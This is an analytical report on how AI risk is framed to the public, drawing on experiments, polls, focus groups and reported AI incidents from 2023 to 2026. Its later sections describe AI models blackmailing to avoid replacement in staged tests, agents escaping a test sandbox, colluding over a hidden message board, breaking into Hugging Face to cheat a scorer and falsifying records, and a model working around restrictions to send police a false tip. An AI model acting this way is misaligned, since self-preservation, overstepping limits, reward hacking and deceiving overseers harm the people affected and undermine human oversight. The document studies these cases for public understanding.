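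In the third experiment, whichever headlines people had read, they considered immediate harms much more likely than catastrophic ones and thought AI more capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if the catastrophic outcomes included human extinction. Perhaps people used the ten-point scale loosely, or found it hard to take seriously a question about something they did not expect to happen.

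None of these three questions measures how worried people are. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried about present risks", but the ratings measure what they believed AI could do, what they expected and how bad they thought it would be. Someone could consider misinformation almost certain and not be very bothered by it. The second experiment did include questions about feelings towards AI and support for AI policies, but the results are not in the main article.

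The article describes the existential narrative as one in which AI escapes human control, with unforeseen and possibly catastrophic consequences. This is closest to a general doom message because it gives the AI no motive. A villain might distract people more than an unspecified catastrophe because it makes a more memorable story, but we can't tell from these experiments.

The experiments also don't measure effects on institutions. Participants could rate every risk a ten, but a legislator who spends an afternoon on one bill can't spend it on another. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To study that, researchers would need to count measures such as hearings, grants and bills before and after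 warnings of extinction became prominent. Even then, the cause of any change would be hard to identify, because AI itself was changing over the same period.

### Messages for a campaign

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would get people to act. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and say they want to mobilize the public to demand regulation. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans, using three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

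Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least persuasive of four messages drawn at random from the 18. A typical message came up about three times per person. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message as persuasive. Jobs came first, children also did very well, and existential risk came last. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so that theme's persuasiveness seems to depend least on exact wording.

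According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

All the scores are relative. A message that lost to one about children could still persuade many people, but the survey had no group that saw no message for comparison. Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. The average for mental health fell sharply because of one message, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. One badly chosen message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way.

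The researchers attribute this partly to people's reluctance to think about death, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for AI, and one of their results is evidence against it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than messages about existential risk, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those messages were about misuse, so having a human enemy may have helped, or nuclear and biological weapons may just have been more familiar. The paper describes existential risk as a diffuse, long-term threat and doesn't give the AI a motive, so it doesn't show how well a villain or indifference framing would have worked.

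The winning theme may not lead to political action either. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. Survey respondents were asked which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but nobody had to do either, and people aren't always good at predicting what will move them to act.

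The researchers describe themselves as part of the AI safety community and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so their interest in mobilization gives them no obvious reason to want existential risk to perform worse than other themes. But they do need a strategy to recommend, and a finding that campaigns should talk about jobs and children is more useful for that purpose than a finding that no theme makes much difference.

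Their strategy reverses the distraction argument. They hope that anger about chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protection, all of which could also help prevent a catastrophe. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy grew into environmental policy. They admit that the anger could produce only age limits on chatbots. Age limits would do nothing about a system that avoids shutdown, so the plan depends on somebody steering public demands towards broader rules.

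### Perceived risk, trust and policy

If people who see more danger in AI also want more regulation, persuading people of the danger might be enough to win their support for it. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, looked for this link in a survey of 1,099 Americans from May to July 2023. They measured perceived risk as respondents' average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI may harm the respondent, that it may harm people in the United States, that it may harm future generations, and that it is likely to cause human extinction.

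Perceived risk was strongly linked to support for regulation. After adjusting for trust, age, politics and other factors, people who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored about half a standard deviation higher on support for slowing AI development and about 0.6 standard deviations higher on support for banning advanced AI. Perceived risk, trust and background together explained 46 percent of the variation in support for each policy, compared with 20 to 28 percent for trust and background alone.

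Yet people could favour strong measures without thinking extinction was likely. Average agreement with the statement about extinction was 3.86, just below the midpoint of 4. Average support for banning AI smarter than humans was 4.66, and support for a global ban on the data centres needed to train it was almost the same. Other fears may explain this support, since respondents agreed most, at 5.07, that AI may harm future generations. The statements gave the AI no motive and mostly didn't specify the kind of harm, so a respondent could agree while thinking of Skynet, a paperclip maximizer or unemployment.

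People who trusted AI systems were less supportive of both policies, and people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of slowing development. People who trusted the government were more supportive of both, presumably because people see little point in asking for rules from a government they think can't enforce them. But this pattern appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other kinds of trust and for people's backgrounds. Without those adjustments, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for either policy.

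A single survey can't show that perceived risk causes support. People who dislike AI for some other reason, such as its effect on art, might agree both that it is dangerous and that the government should slow it down. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which modelled the links between survey answers as a network, found that awareness of AI did not translate directly into support for regulation. One of the best predictors of support was whether people thought existing European rules went far enough. An advocate could therefore teach someone more about AI without changing their view of the law, if that person believes the law already deals with the problem.

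Experiments give better evidence about cause, and in one of them, messages that described no danger changed policy views. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidizing technology that uses AI. The negative messages were about environmental damage, and no message in the experiment described a hostile or indifferent machine. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, texts also changed support for AI, while pictures of Skynet alone did not. Participants in dial tests by Engagious, who turned a dial to rate messages as they heard them, backed safeguards whether or not they feared catastrophe, so that fear isn't necessary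 for support.

### Fear with and without a remedy

Advocates often worry that a frightening message will make people give up. Health researchers have studied this problem for decades because campaigns about smoking or disease often use "fear appeals", messages that try to scare people into protecting themselves.

The extended parallel process model, a widely used theory, predicts that people's reaction to a threat they see as serious depends on whether they believe they can do something effective about it. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that people who believe this try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. People who see no effective response try to control their fear instead, and may avoid the subject, play it down or reject the message.

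Researchers disagree about how well fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes the dispute as unresolved. Opponents say these messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases, while supporters say they improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favoured fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thought them ineffective.

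AI is also a harder case than vaccination. A frightened person can book an injection, but nobody can avoid a misaligned superintelligence on their own. The remedy is collective, so people have to believe both that regulation would work and that their own vote or letter could help bring it about. On the other hand, fear evidently doesn't require a villain, since campaigns have frightened people about viruses, which have no malice.

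The most direct test for AI is a master's dissertation at Oxford, which its author, Johanna, summarizes on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. In the experiment, 1,200 Americans read one of three articles or nothing. All three articles combined misuse with misalignment, saying that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe either because bad people use it or because it gets out of control. One article described only the risks, another was more hopeful and emphasized promising work on reducing them, and the third moved from fear to hope. In the summary, an uncontrolled AI eradicates humans "by accident", which is closer to the indifference framing than to the villain framing.

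Different articles did best on different outcomes:

- **Perceived risk:** The frightening article had the largest effect. The share of people who called the existential risk extremely high was 9 percent, compared with 2 percent in the control group.
- **A federal agency to regulate AI:** All three articles increased support. Average support was highest after the hopeful one, but the three did not differ significantly from each other.
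- **A six-month pause:** The frightening article increased support the most.
- **Reading and talking about the risks:** Both the frightening and the hopeful article made people slightly more likely to say they would do this.

An advocate who measured only perceived risk would choose the frightening article and might not notice that the hopeful one won at least as much support for an agency. The hopeful article's readers were more likely to think regulation would work, and Johanna thinks this partly explains their support. This explanation fits the theory, but it is less certain than the effects of the articles because the experiment assigned what people read, not what they believed about regulation.

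The frightening article offered no remedy, yet it increased support for both policies and made people more willing to read about the risks, rather than making them give up. One reason may be that the survey itself supplied a remedy. People who had just read about catastrophe were then asked about a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, which is an obvious way to address their fear. Someone who reads a similar article at home isn't asked such a question afterwards.

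Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution, because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter also pointed out that because the study used only one article for each tone, some other difference between the articles could have caused the effects. In line with the hopeful result, FrameWorks Institute recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI for the public good. Its research was much larger, with 8,255 participants in interviews, group discussions and survey experiments, according to its *METHODS SUPPLEMENT Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). But the research focused on problems such as bias, so the advice may not apply to extinction.

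We know even less about what people do afterwards. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, with larger effects on attitudes. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in it people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than people who saw one without the fear appeal. Research on AI has a similar gap, because Johanna and Trippenbach et al. both relied on what people said they would do. Hoes and Gilardi came closer to measuring action by including a petition for responsible AI development, but they don't report in their main article whether the headlines made people more likely to sign it.

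## AI misbehaviour from 2023 to 2026 and the credibility of the villain picture

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to imagine what AI might do in future. But since 2023, real systems have misbehaved in ways that newspapers could report. Such an incident can be good evidence that an AI will do harm nobody ordered without being evidence that it is hostile. Interpreting an incident requires knowing what the system did, why it did it and what the public heard.

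### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a group of test users. It ran on an OpenAI model, and users soon discovered its internal code name, Sydney. Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, talked to it for about two hours. When he asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality, it wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. Later it wrote that it loved him and that his marriage was unhappy. It also told a German student who had published its confidential instructions that its rules mattered more than not harming him.

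Sydney could search the web and write, but it couldn't carry out a threat. Microsoft said that in long conversations the chatbot could become confused and tended to copy the user's tone, and it soon limited each conversation to five questions. This explains much of Roose's transcript, since he had asked about a dark side, but it explains less well why the chatbot kept declaring its love for him after he changed the subject. Either way, the transcript is weak evidence of a motive, because a language model learns to continue text and, like a novelist, can produce an angry character without being angry.

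The *Times* printed the whole transcript and put the chatbot's stated wish to be alive in the headline. Roose himself had a more sober worry, that such systems might learn to persuade people to do destructive things. Sydney talked more like a film villain than any later system in the news, though it did much less. It also appeared less than three months after ChatGPT, so its effect on public opinion would be hard to separate from that of chatbots in general.

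### The blackmail tests of 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed the public an AI behaving like a villain, although only in a staged test. It was testing AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known scenario. Claude Opus 4 had access to the email of an invented company and learned from it that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its choices. They left it only two real options, accepting replacement or trying blackmail, and it usually chose blackmail.

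Anthropic then ran simulated scenarios on 16 models from several developers. Nolan gives the blackmail rates of five:

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

A rate of 96 percent means the model sent the threat in nearly every run of one staged scene. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) points out that this isn't a real-world rate, and that Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in actual use. The researchers also said they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real jobs usually offer other options. In a more extreme scenario, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die when he planned to replace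 them and his plans conflicted with their goal. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived".

The models' written reasoning doesn't read like hatred. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which the scenario gave the model the goal of serving American interests. The model wrote that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability", then planned the blackmail. This reasoning treats staying switched on as an instrumental goal and shows no grudge against the man the model was about to threaten. The model also called the plan an ethical grey area, so it seems to have given ethics some weight, but not enough.

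Nolan's headline included the condition that the models' goals or existence were under threat, but no headline has room to describe how the researchers arranged the scene. Almost a year later, The Next Web opened its article with the story of the victim, an executive named Kyle whose wife will find out about his affair. A reader could easily take this memorable version for a story about malice. An Anthropic article about these tests was also one of the three Doomsday texts that Hou and colleagues used.

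### Whether stories about evil AI caused the blackmail

In May 2026 Anthropic traced Claude's blackmail attempts to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a post quoted by Leistner (2026) in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. On this account, Claude had learned from many science fiction stories how a machine behaves when somebody threatens to switch it off, and it imitated that behaviour.

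The claim depends on how companies build chatbots. They first train a model to predict an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to know which stage caused the bad behaviour. The later training might have rewarded it by accident, or it might have come from pretraining and survived because the later training was mostly ordinary chats, which didn't prepare the model to act as an agent with access to somebody's email.

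Anthropic's researchers concluded that pretraining was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter public version of their findings, describes a scaled-down run of the later training in which misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. If that training had rewarded misbehaviour, the rate should have risen. The researchers also changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under other names than under the name Claude. They think a model that isn't playing Claude falls back on what it has learned about AI characters in general.

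They then tried to change what the model had learned by training it on generated stories in which an AI behaves well, none of them specifically about blackmail, followed by some ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories. Training on a larger mixture of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles Claude should follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

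These results are decent evidence that the blackmail came from pretraining, but much weaker evidence that it came from stories about evil AI, because pretraining text also contains crime novels, news reports about human blackmailers and essays explaining why an AI would resist shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely learned" its expectations from science fiction. They report no direct test of this, which would have required training one model with the hostile stories and another without them.

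The success of the good stories doesn't show what caused the misbehaviour either, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. The researchers' most efficient remedy consisted of chats, unrelated to fictional machines, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these chats reduced misbehaviour as much as about 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the test. If we could infer the cause from the remedy, this result would suggest that Claude had too little practice in ethical reasoning rather than too much exposure to stories about villainous AI.

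Another, simpler explanation is that blackmail served the model's goal. The researchers gave the model a goal, a threat to that goal and one effective way to remove the threat. A system that plans well might arrive at blackmail in that situation even if it had never come across HAL. The two explanations are compatible, since stories could make a model more likely to consider a plan that also serves its goal.

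Other critics attacked the assumptions behind the claim. Constellationism's *Rousseau with GPUs* accepts the technical results but compares Anthropic's explanation to the idea of the noble savage, a being naturally good until society corrupts it. The Next Web called the explanation plausible but doubted it was complete. It added that the executive in the scenario would be no better off if the AI was only imitating a villain.

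The press mostly reported the claim as a criticism of science fiction. A typical headline, from Ars Technica, was *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The Next Web listed online discussions of Skynet, fan fiction about HAL and earnest articles about misalignment among the causes. Piper had objected to the Terminator because it gives people the wrong idea about AI. If Anthropic is right, such stories can also mislead AI models about themselves, which gives advocates a new reason to avoid them.

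But the same reason would count against the indifference picture, because a paperclip maximizer that resists shutdown is also an AI interested in self-preservation, and a model could learn self-preservation from it just as well. A writer who took the worry seriously would have to either stop describing the danger in any detail or write about machines that accept correction. One more article would make very little difference to a model that learns from much of the internet. No one knows whether the claim made the public more or less afraid of AI.

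### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of AI agents did damage outside a laboratory. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the break-in.

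OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their refusals and set them practice tasks in an isolated environment. The models escaped that environment onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" and went to extreme lengths for a rather narrow goal. It had told them to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, so they went beyond an instruction rather than acting without one.

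METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the findings. Much of what the agents did looks like a conspiracy. About 1,200 of them, running in separate environments, used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some tried to falsify the record of their actions.

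The agents' motive was modest compared with their methods. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They hid their cheating because they mistakenly believed the scorer would fail them for it. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some agents ended their own runs on purpose so that the others could learn from the result, whereas Skynet goes to war to avoid being switched off.

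The evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning isn't a complete record of why it acts, and because OpenAI supplied the transcripts and set the scope of the investigation, although it didn't pay for it. Still, two accounts from different organizations agree that the agents were trying to get a test result, which fits the indifference framing far better than the villain framing. Hugging Face was harmed because it had something useful, which is roughly Yudkowsky's point about atoms. The test never put people's lives in the agents' way, so how far they would have gone in that case is unknown.

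Stories about evil AI don't explain the break-in very well. Cheating to get a good score, which researchers call reward hacking, is a known failing of systems that learn from rewards. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encourages it. A company could therefore train its models not to blackmail people and still have agents that break into systems to get the answers.

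In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belong to US government agencies. Usually Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, which has a perfect score on Anthropic's blackmail test, sent the Philadelphia police false information about unsolved murders. Fortune described the case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

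### "Skynet Day"

OpenAI published its explanation with the news of the break-in, but journalists' headlines varied. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) is neutral. Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) suggests stealth, but the full headline also gives the motive, which was to cheat on an evaluation. Fatimah's headline, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), omits the motive, but her article explains that the agent was trying to satisfy its testing goal.

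The contrast is sharpest in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. The article quotes Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at the University of Oxford, who said "The model wasn’t malicious". Torr thought the break-in illustrated badly specified goals and compared AI to the genie in *Aladdin*, who grants exactly what you ask for. The full article gives a good account of the indifference picture, but people who saw only the headline would have had just the word "rogue", which can mean either out of control or dishonest. These few articles aren't a sample of the coverage, so they can't show how common either version was.

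The Associated Press story *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), published by ABC News, calls "Skynet Day" the new shorthand for 22 July 2026 but doesn't show how many people used the term. The day's events reminded the reporters of the alien queen in *Aliens* learning to use a lift, the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* opening a door, and HAL reading the astronauts' lips. They also made clear that the Skynet of the films is not imminent, and described its war on humanity as an attempt to preserve itself.

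These scenes are mostly about ability. The velociraptors don't hate the children they are hunting, and the scene is frightening because the door was supposed to keep them out. A reader could conclude from the article that AI systems are cleverer and harder to contain than their makers expected, which is true of the break-in, without thinking that they bear anyone ill will. But the word "Skynet" suggests an enemy to people who remember the metal skeleton from *The Terminator* better than the plot. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress cited the break-in in a bill within days.

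### What focus groups made of the break-in

The most direct evidence that the break-in changed minds comes from dial tests by Engagious, which was looking for a message that would win support for AI safety rules. The firm tested groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July 2026, and ran a second round on 13 and 20 August.

The July script told people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in, which it reports was considerably more persuasive. Many participants were horrified and no longer saw the dangers as implausible fearmongering.

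Participants in August also began to talk about films and television, mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001*, *I, Robot*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious suggests that the August script prompted these references by acknowledging the "science fiction" and "Hollywood" side of AI risk. The references may therefore not show that a real incident had made the villain picture more vivid.

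The list of titles also doesn't show that anyone had come to believe in machines that hate people. *Maximum Overdrive*, in which lorries and other machines start killing people, is close to a pure villain story. In *I, Robot*, the central computer seizes control because it concludes that people need protection from themselves. HAL is a borderline case. The students interviewed in Budapest also used films as shorthand for futures they didn't expect. A participant who said "It's like *The Terminator*" might have meant that the AI was hostile, that it had escaped, or just that the story sounded like a film.

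The tests are weak evidence about persuasion for other reasons too. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, and its summary gives neither the number of participants nor their dial ratings. The August groups may have been more worried to begin with, since more news about the break-in had come out by then. Engagious had also replaced a poorly received argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better, so the August participants may already have liked the message more when they heard about catastrophe.

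Engagious summarizes the account as a model escaping its "sandbox", hacking others and engaging in deception. This is accurate enough, but it doesn't specify whom the agents were deceiving or why. People who hear about deception may imagine an AI plotting against humanity, whereas Greenblatt found agents that were mainly trying to fool a scoring program.

A better test would randomly assign people to hear the executives' warnings, an account of the break-in that includes the agents' motive, or an account that omits it, and would mention films to half of each group. Until someone runs such a test, the effect Engagious describes is plausible but unmeasured.

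### Polls before and after July 2026

If the break-in had changed national opinion, polls with the same question before and after it might show a jump, but few published polls allow that comparison. Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and repeated the question in September. Weimer's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (2026) reports a poll from around the start of June on whether people trust AI to make ethical decisions, and YouGov (2026) polled on the same topic from 25 to 27 July. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers a much longer period.

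| American adults who | Before the break-in | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Do not trust AI to make ethical decisions | About 75% (May–June 2026) | 73% (July 2026) |
| Are concerned about AI ending humanity: liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| Are concerned about AI ending humanity: conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

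The top two rows show no jump. Both differences are within the polls' margins of error, which are a little over three points each. But these questions may be poor measures of the incident's effect on opinion. News that an agent broke into a technology company to cheat on a test wouldn't necessarily change what people expect from AI in daily life, and three-quarters of Americans already distrusted AI's ethics. The July poll also began only four days after OpenAI's disclosure. Most people in the August focus groups still hadn't heard of the incident, so most people in the poll probably hadn't either.

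Concern about human extinction rose among liberals over three years, and the increase began before the break-in. An earlier YouGov article found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race than in March 2025. But general unease about AI hardly changed before the break-in. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in late June 2026, compared with 50 percent a year earlier.

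By September, public opinion did seem to be changing. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of Independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But the break-in had happened two months earlier, and there had been more recent news. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll that followed warnings from industry figures, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also came after a week of warnings about AI.

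The political split is some reason to think that executives' warnings did more than the Hugging Face break-in to raise concern about extinction. In the focus groups, the warnings persuaded liberals but not conservatives, whereas the story of the break-in persuaded both. Nationally, concern rose among liberals and did not change among conservatives. This is what we would expect if most people had heard the warnings and few had heard the story. It is far from proof, because liberals and conservatives differ in many other ways, including how they feel about technology companies and the government in power.

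The autumn polls show that many people find autonomous harm believable. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Pollsters don't seem to have asked either question in the same form before, so these results can't be attributed to the incidents. The March figure of 80 percent comes from a question about AI in general, so it isn't directly comparable. Belief in a catastrophe was also common beforehand. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27 percent of registered voters in a poll that ended on 3 June thought human extinction from AI likely, though only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

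Even after the break-in, 52 percent of people told Quinnipiac they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, compared with 33 percent who worried more about autonomous AI agents. A public that had come to see AI as a hostile power in its own right would probably have worried more about the agents. Views on the pace of development also look steady after July. YouGov found that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly just after OpenAI's disclosure, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports almost the same figure from a different pollster in October.

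None of these polls asked why an AI would harm anyone. A person who worries that models will "act on their own" could have in mind Skynet or an agent that will do anything for a high score. The evidence that incidents made hostility more believable is therefore limited to films that focus group participants mentioned after a script had mentioned Hollywood, and headlines containing the word "rogue". There is better evidence that incidents made autonomous harm more believable, though it also comes mainly from the focus groups. Participants who had dismissed the danger as conjecture took it seriously once they heard that AI agents had already broken into a company, and they could do so without deciding whether the agents were hostile.

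## How lawmakers describe the threat and what they propose

American politicians who responded to the Hugging Face break-in often described a runaway machine, but many of their proposals were aimed at the company that made it. People in a focus group can be alarmed by an AI agent before they decide why it misbehaved, but lawmakers have to propose a remedy, and a remedy usually implies a cause. The government needs a way to stop the machine if it is an enemy, but it needs power over the company if the company trained the machine badly or gave it a careless goal.

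### The campaign against "killer robots"

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons faced the Terminator problem more than a decade earlier, and theirs is the best-studied case. For an article published in 2016, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed the campaign's main events to explore how science fiction affects policymaking. She had already told much of the story in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014).

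Journalists were comparing military robots to films by 2007. When worried scientists asked disarmament organizations for help, the organizations at first refused because they expected people to dismiss the issue as science fiction. They didn't launch a campaign until 2013, and by then they had decided to use the "killer robots" label themselves. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, thought science fiction would be "the elephant in the room" if nobody mentioned it, so a speaker should bring it up and then move on to real weapons. His advice is similar to Yglesias's for the researcher at a party. The campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, sounded more like Piper when she said the first press release had made clear that campaigners were not talking about the Terminator.

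The campaigners also chose their words to suit the audience. Their press releases used "killer robots" because the public would understand it. They used "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control" with governments and military lawyers. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham.

In May 2014, experts and delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. According to Carpenter, no campaigner against them mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in the formal debate. The speakers who brought up science fiction were defending the weapons and wanted to portray the campaign as hype. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" rather than demonize the weapons. As Piper would have predicted, the film helped the campaign's opponents more than the campaign itself.

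This is good evidence of what campaigners believed and did, but not of how diplomats reacted. Carpenter's 2014 article quotes no delegate who took the issue less seriously because of a film, and she wrote it to defend the campaign against the charge of scaremongering. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) found that the campaign had created a sense of urgency and won the support of a number of governments, but after a decade still hadn't achieved the legal norm it wanted. This doesn't settle the matter either, because governments that hoped to use such weapons had reason to resist a ban however the weapons were described.

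### Letters to OpenAI

Members of Congress began to respond within a day of OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called the news "extremely alarming". He asked for mandatory independent safety tests, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). The following week Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, told a hearing that a model had broken "out of the sandbox". According to the Senate Commerce Committee's account, she wanted federal experts to lead the testing of the most advanced models.

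On 31 July Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing about models "escaping a testing environment". They attribute no motive to the models in their letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), which is mostly about how OpenAI secures and monitors its tests and why it apparently failed to notice the attack as it happened.

A longer letter of 10 August, available from Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), has 29 signatures and uses stronger language. It considers what it would mean for national security if "a rogue AI model" had hacked other firms "in defiance of human commands". "Defiance" suggests that the model has a will of its own, which is at least partly a villain framing. But most of the letter's 23 numbered questions are about OpenAI, including when the company found out, whether anybody had warned it, whether it was monitoring the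 agent, and whether it had kept to its own safety framework.

The signatories asked what the agent's objective was and why it acquired that objective. They also requested the instructions and scoring incentives that OpenAI had given the models, along with the models' written reasoning. An investigator would need those records to tell whether a machine was hostile or pursuing a high score, so the signatories had not just assumed it was hostile. In another question, they cited a Reuters report that an agent had left notes on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints. Instrumental convergence would give a system with almost any goal a reason to leave such notes, even though they sound like a call to revolt.

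Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a Senate investigation into OpenAI on 10 September. His letter to the company refers to "AI models going rogue" (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). He called it reckless for OpenAI to continue testing after detecting the behaviour, and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). He also used recent warnings about existential risk to support the inquiry (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In Entman's terms, Hawley defines the models as part of the problem but directs his moral judgement at the people who ran them.

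### The "Rogue AI" hearing

On 30 September Hawley chaired "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", a hearing of the Senate's disaster management subcommittee (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). The title would suit a hearing about a foreign enemy, but the testimony, which Liu (2026) describes in detail in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, was more precise.

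Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of a "much more ambitious goal", by which he meant the agents' efforts to cheat on their tests and hide the cheating. Somebody who heard only the quoted phrase might imagine a plan to take over the world.

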